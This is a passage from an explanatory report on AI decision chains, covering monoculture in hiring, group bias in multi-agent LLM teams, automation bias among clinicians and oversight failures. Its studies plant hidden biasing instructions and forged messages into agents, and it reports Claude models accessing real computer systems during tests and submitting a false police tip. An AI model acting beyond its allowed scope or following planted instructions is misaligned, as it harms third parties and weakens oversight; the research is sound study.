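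The researchers then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions, applicants needed to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

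Averages can also hide bias. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But although the company had tried to remove bias from each model, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

These results don't prove that the shared vendor caused all the repeated rejection. Some applicants may suit fewer jobs, in which case even employers with separate models would tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with a study in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing,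 so employers had far fewer real differences to agree on than they would with actual applicants.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) finds the same difficulty in measuring agreement between language models. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their results are independent, they should agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 68% of questions. But if each model gets every question right in an easy half of the test and 60% right in a hard half, they should agree on 76%, even with neither influencing the other.

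When Jo and colleagues took difficulty into account for 72 language models, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. This doesn't prove the models were independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard.

### Whether a shared model shuts out more people

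Even if monoculture causes the same people to be rejected repeatedly, it may not increase the number who end up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left out whether or not employers share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list, so someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

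A shared algorithm changes who is left out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one is more dangerous for the group it ranks last, because using several would give that group's members other chances. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined results of many.

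Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses information. Separate algorithms bring different judgements together and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. A single algorithm that combined all the separate ones could do as well, but they are unsure whether employers could build one in practice.

Their argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs. Lenders may instead approve everyone above a certain score, in which case sharing a model can increase the number of good applicants who get no loan. Separate models also give unqualified applicants more chances. If three lenders each approve 10% of them, and their mistakes are independent, 27% will get at least one loan, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model.

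## Group bias in teams of language-model agents

The theorems on fair parts assume that each stage follows a fixed rule. Agents that discuss a case can change one another's answers, so a team may be more or less biased than any of its members. Experiments have found both outcomes. When models have only their own biases, discussing a decision about income or credit narrows the gap between men and women more often than it widens it. Most of the large increases in bias come from experiments in which researchers told agents to favour a group, to represent one, or to take race and gender into account.

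### Teams that judged income and credit

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams, each with three different models from a pool of ten that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Twelve teams judged whether each of 488 people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. The other eight judged whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds or until all three agreed. Each team tried both an open discussion from the start and a format in which every agent first wrote a draft alone.

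The table gives the gap in accuracy between men and women for three of the income teams, in percentage points.

| Team | Each member alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

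The Mistral Nemo team was more biased than any of its members, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash team was less biased than any of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from its members' biases. But the differences are small. If the sample, like the full census dataset, is about one-third women, different answers for three women would explain the rise from 11.5 to 13.3 points.

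The ranking also depends on the measure. Equal opportunity here compares women and men who actually earn more than $50,000. On this measure, the Mistral Nemo team, which looked worst on accuracy, had a gap of only 0.3 points in open discussion, while its members had gaps of 6.9 to 15.1 points.

Across all the teams, the median gap between groups fell on five of the six measures in both datasets. Madigan and colleagues call the reductions modest, which is true of accuracy, where the gap fell by 3% for income and 8% for credit. But the median gap fell by about 28% in equalized odds and by 80% in equal opportunity. The median gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, grew by 6% for income and 10% for credit.

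In the worst cases, a team's gap was about ten times that of one of its members. The most extreme example appears to be the team of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose precision gap of 25.6 points was 11 times Grok 4's gap of 2.3 but smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 27.7. When one member's gap is close to zero, this ratio can be large even if the team's gap falls between those of its members.

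Discussion may not have caused all of these changes, because team members had to explain their answers while the single models had to answer without giving reasons. A fairer comparison would have let the single models explain their answers too.

### How a small leaning becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a team can become more biased than its members, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Suppose each agent chooses between two options, counted as −1 and +1, and m is the average choice. Leaving out random variation, the average in the next round is

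m′ = tanh(cm + h).

Here h is each agent's own leaning, and c is the pull of the other agents. The pull is stronger when agents conform readily or read many others. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, shrinks both c and h.

If h is 0.1, an agent working alone picks the favoured option about 55% of the time. When agents influence one another, the share levels off at about 60% if c is 0.5 and about 95% if c is 1.5. Amplification goes from mild to strong around c = 1, so a small change in a team's design can have a large effect on its bias.

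Okawa tested this by having agents assign jobs, such as coordinating security or arranging food, to either a man or a woman. At low temperatures, teams built on Llama 3.1 405B went from a moderate leaning to almost complete agreement within a few rounds. Higher temperatures weakened the consensus. Okawa's estimates of c from the discussions differed between models. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest pull towards the majority, while the GPT models had a negative value and tended to move away from it.

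### Agents instructed to favour a group

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased some of the agents they used to predict whether secondary-school students would pass or fail a course. These agents had hidden instructions to favour either female or male students in borderline cases.

The researchers measured the effect with a score called Favor Bias Strength:

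FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d).

Here b is the share of a group predicted to fail without the biased instruction, r is the share with it, and f and d mark the favoured and disfavoured groups. Suppose a system predicts that 30% of each group will fail without the instruction, but 20% of female students and 35% of male students with it. The predicted failure rate falls by 0.10 for the favoured group and rises by 0.05 for the other, which adds up to a score of 0.15. In the experiments, most of the effect came from leniency towards the favoured group.

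A score of zero means only that the instruction didn't change the difference between the groups, so a system that was already biased can still score zero.

Wu and colleagues compared a single agent with two longer chains. In the longest chain, an explanation agent described patterns in the data and a prediction agent made a forecast. A conventional statistical model, calibrated so that its probabilities matched actual pass rates, made its own forecast. If the two forecasts agreed, the system used the statistical model's probability. If they disagreed, a judge agent decided.

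The table gives the scores for the mathematics course when the instruction favoured female students. The middle column is the sum of the effects of separately biasing each of the three agents in the longest chain.

| Model | Single biased agent | Longest chain, separate effects added | Longest chain, all agents biased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
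| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues report that biased agents together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Gemini 3 clearly showed this, with a combined score almost twice the sum. GPT-5.4's combined score exceeded the sum by 0.033, which is close to the margin of error, and the other three models' scores were below the sum. In the two-agent chain, even Gemini 3's combined score of 0.497 was well below the sum of 0.704.

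When only the prediction agent was biased, adding the calibrated statistical model and the judge reduced the average score by 74%, because the statistical model never received the instruction. When every agent was biased, the average score was still about 30% lower than in the two-agent chain with both agents biased. The reduction was smaller because the judge received the disputed cases with the same instruction. With four of the five language models, the longest chain with every agent biased also scored lower than a single biased agent. However, a statistical model trained on past decisions can have its own group biases, which this score would not detect.

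### Biased answers planted in a team

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five agents, running on Qwen and Gemma models, that predicted people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. A hidden instruction doesn't control exactly what an agent tells the others, so the researchers replaced some agents' messages with prepared ones. The prepared answer was always yes for men and no for women, whatever the facts, and came with an openly sexist reason.

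The size of the effect depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, a single planted message could widen the gap in equal opportunity by 70 percentage points. When every agent read all the others and the team took a majority vote, the largest increase was 25 points, even with four of the five agents replaced at the start. Answers planted late in a chain generally had more effect than early ones, since fewer agents remained to correct them.

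The models also reacted differently to the planted bias. Qwen3-8B followed it, but Gemma-4-26B moved away from it in chains. Gemma-4-12B often changed its answers without favouring either group. In one chain it changed up to 20% of final decisions. The gap in equal opportunity hardly moved because the changes affected both groups or cancelled out, so an auditor who checked only that gap would have missed them.

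Bias was harder to resist after another agent had reworded it. In a ring of Qwen3-8B agents, where the last agent reports back to the first, the first agent changed about 14% of its final answers when it read a sexist message directly. It changed about 28% when the researchers planted the message one agent earlier, so that the last agent passed on its own version. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions. They dismissed a woman's education or investment income as weak evidence, but accepted similar evidence for a man.

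### Stereotypes under cooperation, debate and competition

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have no factual basis for an answer. For example, a question might describe a young and an old job applicant and ask which one struggles with computers. The correct answer is "unknown", and the other two options express stereotypes. Four agents answered separately and then discussed the question, with instructions to cooperate, debate or compete.

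Some agents also had to speak for a social group. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini avoided stereotypes on BBQ, one of three question sets. A team succeeded only if all four agents avoided stereotypes in their final answers.

| | Agents represent groups in the question | Agents represent other groups | Agents have no group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Cooperation | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
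| Debate | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Competition | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

When agents had no group identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference on these questions. Competition between agents that represented the groups in question was by far the most harmful. These agents defended their own group and made increasingly extreme claims.

Counting a team as successful only when every agent succeeds makes teams look worse than single agents. If four agents each avoid stereotypes 86.4% of the time, independently, all four will do so only 56% of the time. The results for cooperation and debate are well above 56%, so they don't show that the average agent became more biased. The 26.7% for competition is far below it, which suggests a real increase in bias.

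Nguyen and colleagues also followed the answers from round to round. In the worst conditions, a stereotype first emerged during the discussion in about 70% of conversations, stereotyped answers that had already appeared spread to more than 80% of the agents that could still adopt them, and the number of stereotyped answers grew to more than three times the number at the start. Most of the spread happened in the first round.

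The ratio of final to starting stereotyped answers can be misleading. In a team of four, the number can quadruple if one agent starts with a stereotyped answer, but it can grow by at most a third if three do. With a small GPT model, stereotyped answers more than doubled under cooperation and debate but fell slightly under competition, even though competitive teams finished with far more of them than the others. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, had its largest growth under competition.

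### Whether varied roles cancel bias

Designers often give agents different professions or tasks in the hope that varied viewpoints will balance one another. Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* with 70 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive a kidney or a visa. Each scenario had three candidates with similar circumstances but different ages, genders and races. Every agent divided 100% among the three and passed on its reasoning.

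The researchers measured how uneven each division was with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. With three options, their version equals two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest share. In a chain of four identical agents, the coefficient rose between the first agent and the last for seven of eight models. The average difference between the highest and lowest share grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and shrank from about 22 to 18 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

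Chains of agents with different roles (a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant) generally became more uneven too. Adding a "reflector" to review the earlier reasoning reduced the unevenness with some models, but the summarising agent that followed usually increased it again. When a team combined DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o Mini, unevenness rose by an amount between the increases for teams that used only one of the two models.

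These results are weaker evidence of group bias than the paper's title suggests. The instructions told agents to consider age, race and gender and to choose someone, so an agent that followed them had to use those characteristics. The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure who benefits. If a chain strongly favours a woman in one case and a man in the next, the score rises although neither gender gains overall. Some preferences may be defensible, such as one example in which agents increasingly favoured a 50-year-old for a kidney over patients of 80 and 90.

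Li and colleagues found that the last agent in chains of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. There is no such breakdown for the first agent, so it is unclear how much of this preference the chain added.

Another experiment added a sentence to a visa scenario saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. Without it, a Gemini model gave the youngest applicant 40%. With it, the first agent gave him 60% and the next three gave him 70%. Most of the increase therefore came before any discussion, and only the second agent added to it.

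Other evidence is more favourable to variety within a team. Okawa found that teams combining GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached a weaker biased consensus than teams of three identical models. Giving agents specialised roles can also help if the roles target a known bias. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Klisura and colleagues that used agents with separate roles, including one that standardised dialect, to make answers about privacy policies differ less between dialects.

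### A judge that approved almost everyone

A team can also appear fair because it barely distinguishes between applicants. In the credit experiment of Bajaj and colleagues, one arrangement used a judge to combine four separate decisions. Running on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it approved 98.3% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores and 100% of the rest. When the same model worked in a sequence, it approved 73% of applicants with low scores and 88% of those with high scores.

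When a system approves nearly everyone, approval rates can't differ much between two groups of equal size. If it approves 98.3% of people overall, the lower group's rate must be at least 96.6% of the higher group's, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. A system that approved everyone would also satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, but the lender would learn nothing about risk, and some borrowers would receive loans they couldn't repay.

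Bajaj and colleagues suggest that the judge caused the result by defaulting to approval when the other agents disagreed, but lenient agents may also have contributed. They also state that the system treated groups equally but don't publish approval rates by group. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same arrangement still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. An auditor can detect this failure by checking approval rates at each level of risk as well as in each group.

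### Why the experiments disagree

The source of the bias helps explain why two of the studies conflict. Chataigner and colleagues found that teams with many links between agents resisted bias better than chains, while Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. In the Nguyen study, which used five cooperating agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, all five avoided stereotypes in 83.9% of conversations when arranged in a chain, but in only 70.7% when each agent read all the others' output.

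A planted answer usually starts as a minority view, so more links expose each agent to more opposition to it, and a majority vote removes much of its remaining influence. But agents built on one model may share its stereotypes, and more links then give each agent more confirmation of them. Okawa's formula predicts the same effect, because reading more agents raises c. The two studies also set different standards, because a majority vote can still be correct with two biased agents out of five, while Nguyen and colleagues' measure allows none.

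Discussion often reduced bias in the income and credit tasks but increased it in many of the others, possibly because the tasks differ in how much relevant evidence they give the agents. A person's occupation and working hours are evidence about income, so agents can use them to correct one another. A question whose correct answer is "unknown" offers no such evidence, and when agents must choose between similar candidates, they have little except age, race and gender to distinguish them.

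### Newer models and real decisions

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models were not consistently more resistant to bias. GPT-5.4 barely reacted to most of the hidden instructions, but Gemini 3 reacted more strongly than any other model Wu and colleagues tested. Among the small open models, Qwen3.5-9B generally changed less than the older Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B became more resistant when it reasoned before answering. Gemma-4-26B was more sensitive than the smaller Gemma-4-12B in several arrangements.

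The experiments also differ from real decisions in ways that could make bias either easier or harder to correct. Most gave every agent the same short description and asked all of them the same question. In a company, the agent that makes the decision may have only another agent's summary. Real bias is also rarely as obvious as a message saying that women don't earn much. Madigan and colleagues come closest to a lender's ordinary use of AI, but their credit records are from the 1970s and they compared only men and women. Their results give a lender reason to test its own team of agents as a whole, but not to assume that the team will be more biased than a single model.

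## Why the people overseeing a chain miss its harms

Most chains that make decisions about people include someone who can stop a bad result, such as the doctor who signs a note or the official who confirms a denial. That person may accept the machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. She may see only the final output, or only averages that hide harm to one group. Or nobody may be responsible for the chain as a whole. These four causes need different remedies, because even a very sceptical reviewer can't find a fact that is missing from the note she reads.

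Researchers have run many experiments on automation bias. The evidence for the other three causes is thinner and comes mostly from case reports and experiments designed for other purposes.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to find out how ChatGPT's mistakes affect physicians (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary medical references and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

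Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if the other half did no harm. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

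Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that it may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads a mistaken laboratory report will also do worse, even with no special trust in machines. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because no group received the same wrong advice from a person. It also had no group that worked without advice, so the 14 points combine the benefit of good advice to one group with the harm of bad advice to the other.

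*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this kind of research more broadly, arguing that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians.

The dispute affects the remedy. A warning may be enough if physicians trust machines too much, but if they lack correct information, they need another source of it.

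### A warning beside the recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each case. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families.

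The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and can't be compared closely. The interval includes both a very small benefit and one nearly as large as the loss.

The result fits both sides of the dispute. The warnings may have made physicians less trusting, but the score also gave them new information about whether a particular recommendation was likely to be right. Physicians received both parts of the warning together, so the trial doesn't show which part helped.

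The method also works only if the three rating models don't share ChatGPT's mistake. If all four models make the same error, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has more reason to accept it.

### Why clinicians sometimes resist

Wrong AI advice misleads some people more than others. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and elsewhere on diagnosing skin disease from images. Non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. AI advice generally made both groups more accurate, but the non-experts tended to trust it whether it was right or wrong, while the clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes.

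Non-experts deferred most when a language model explained the prediction in plain language. They found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones, and the language model's help made them more confident in their wrong answers. The clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. People deferred more when the explanation came before they had made their own diagnosis, which supports this account. However, the two groups did different tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

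Xu's account may also explain why the physicians in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice despite their training. They could read ChatGPT's recommendation before settling on a diagnosis.

In the clinic example, the doctor can check the note against her memory of the visit. A physician who reviews requests for the insurer may have the same medical training, but she wasn't in the room, so she is no better placed than a non-expert to know what treatment the patient has had.

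### Biased advice with an explanation attached

If overseers could see how a model reached its answer, they might notice when it relied on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, in an experiment published in *JAMA* and summarised in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*. About 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged whether hospital patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, then six more with a model's predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients.

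Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unbiased model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Unlike the first trial in Pakistan, this experiment compared bad advice with no advice, so it shows that biased predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were working alone. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. In the heart-failure example, the explanation highlighted the patient's body fat, which should have alerted a clinician that the model was using the wrong evidence.

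Later studies of explanations have found mixed effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer more accurately when predictions came with explanations, and their experience made no clear difference to the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight studies, or about 16% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

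These figures are averages over right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether explanations help people reject the wrong advice. An explanation can make both good and bad predictions more persuasive and still raise average accuracy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, including one in which the explanations had no connection with how the algorithm worked. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people didn't learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds with an explanation of the algorithm.

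In a chain, an explanation is further limited because it usually covers only one stage. The insurer's model could produce an accurate explanation that it recommended denial because the note records no physiotherapy. A reviewer would find that explanation reasonable, and it would give her no reason to suspect the transcript.

### Overseers of a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for pay or decided how much of a loan to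 return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

Some professionals worked without a model. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

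The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, it turned into a preference for men, and the professionals also discriminated against Italians.

This happened even though they didn't follow the models very closely. When one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A model can evidently change how a group fares even when the people using it often ignore its advice, because its small influences all push in the same direction.

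EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment clearly supports the first point, but it supports the second mainly for the fair model, whose users continued to discriminate by nationality. It did not compare the decisions of people using the generic model with decisions that model made alone. Since people followed the generic model's grades so loosely, they probably weakened its bias without removing it.

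Incentives also discouraged participants from correcting the models. Following either model completely would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. The task was artificial, but a bank employee whose bonus depends on repayment could face the same conflict.

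### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many governments treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. Green examined 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms by public bodies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably works. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result. Officials with real discretion often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently detained defendants whom a risk score recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The policies don't define meaningful involvement, and the explanations they recommend have mostly failed in experiments.

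The task itself is also a problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice has also improved results in some experiments, and the MIT researchers suggest a similar approach. But a reviewer can make a useful preliminary decision only if she has evidence from outside the chain.

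### Seeing only the final output

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged one model's advice about a case they could also examine themselves. No participant oversaw a chain in which an error had passed through several models. The trial with the warnings comes closest, because three models rated a fourth model's recommendation, but the physicians could still examine the original case.

People who oversee the end of a chain often miss its harms. Suppose an insurer's system recommends denying 1,000 scans, and 100 of the denials are wrong because the transcripts omitted earlier physiotherapy. None of the 1,000 notes the reviewer reads mentions physiotherapy, so the wrong denials look like the other 900. The notes also don't show which words the speech recogniser transcribed with low confidence. If she picks 50 cases at random and calls the clinics, she will find about five of the mistakes,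 and she can miss the other 95 even if she doesn't defer to the system.

She would improve with practice if she later learned which denials had been wrong. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they received no such feedback, either on their own decisions or on the AI's. The insurance-approval team Pan and colleagues interviewed had the same problem.

Keeping a record of every stage helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

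Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them, so it had Claude do it. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

These were mostly records of tests and training, not of a chain that makes decisions about people. But a busy chain also produces too many handoffs for people to read. If another model reads them instead, people have to decide how far to trust that model's reports.

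### Averages that hide a group

An overseer who sees thousands of results usually sees them as averages. The results of Jabbour and colleagues can illustrate how much harm an average can hide. Suppose a hospital's model is biased against one group of patients and works well for everyone else. If x is the group's share of all patients, and clinicians respond as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy changes by

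2.9(1 − x) − 11.3x

percentage points. If the group makes up 10% of patients, accuracy rises from 73% to about 74.5%. The hospital sees an improvement, although clinicians now diagnose one patient in ten much less accurately than before. Overall accuracy improves as long as the group makes up less than about 20% of patients.

Explanations would make this harm harder to see. With them, the change in average accuracy is 4.4(1 − x) − 9.1x, where x is the group's share of patients. This stays positive until the group reaches about 33% of patients. Explanations slightly improve accuracy for the group, but they also improve it for everyone else, so the average can hide harm to a larger share of patients.

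In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, and neither model increased their earnings compared with working alone. A manager who monitored only those two figures would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other, although one removed a gender gap and the other reversed it.

Averages can also combine mistakes of very different importance. In the MIT experiment, non-experts became more accurate mainly because the AI helped them recognise moles that weren't cancerous. An overall score doesn't show whether they also became better at finding the cancerous ones, which matters more to patients.

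Even the tools for oversight can work less well for some groups, and a single reliability figure for all cases would hide the difference. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback to surgeons* examined a system that assesses surgeons' skill from video and highlights the parts that support its assessment. For one skill, the reliability of these highlights was about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for operations on larger ones, where 1 is perfect.

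An overseer can avoid some of these mistakes by checking results for each group. Testing each stage separately isn't enough, because small gaps between groups can multiply along the chain.

### Nobody in charge of the whole chain

In the clinic example, every organisation could defend its part. Even the company that supplied the speech recogniser could point to a low overall error rate. The doctor signed the note, so she would probably take the blame, although she had no control over how any of the models worked.

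Green argues that human-oversight policies encourage this outcome. They hold the person nearest to the decision accountable for it, while the managers who chose the system and the companies that built it can point to that person as the safeguard. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green recommends that, before using an algorithm, an agency justify it in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval.

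Gaps in oversight can also arise between organisations that work together. The four incidents that Anthropic found all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner.

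A false police tip shows how long such a mistake can go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

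Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Most of the delay apparently came before the company knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it.

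Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's recent cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal. That appears to be true of the form submission, because the police found that the tip it contained was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

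The case is only partly an example of diffused responsibility, because Anthropic ran the test and was clearly responsible for it. But Anthropic had records of what Claude had done, the website had records of what it had received, and nobody compared them for months. The spam label kept the false tip from reaching detectives, but it also meant that none of them asked where it had come from.

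## Health care: from measurement to diagnosis and treatment

A clinician who checks an AI recommendation against a patient's chart still relies on the measurements in the chart. If a sensor works less well for one group of patients, biased readings enter the chain before any model runs. Bias can also enter when developers choose which outcome a model should predict, and later when AI agents select tools or combine opinions.

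The evidence on sensors and on the choice of outcome comes mostly from real patients' records, while the evidence on medical agents comes from test questions. Test questions can show how agents go wrong but not how often patients are harmed.

### How a pulse oximeter misreads darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light absorbed. Skin pigment affects the absorption, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin. A more accurate test needs blood from an artery. Doctors call it hidden hypoxaemia when the blood test shows dangerously low oxygen, usually a saturation below 88%, but the oximeter reading is reassuring.

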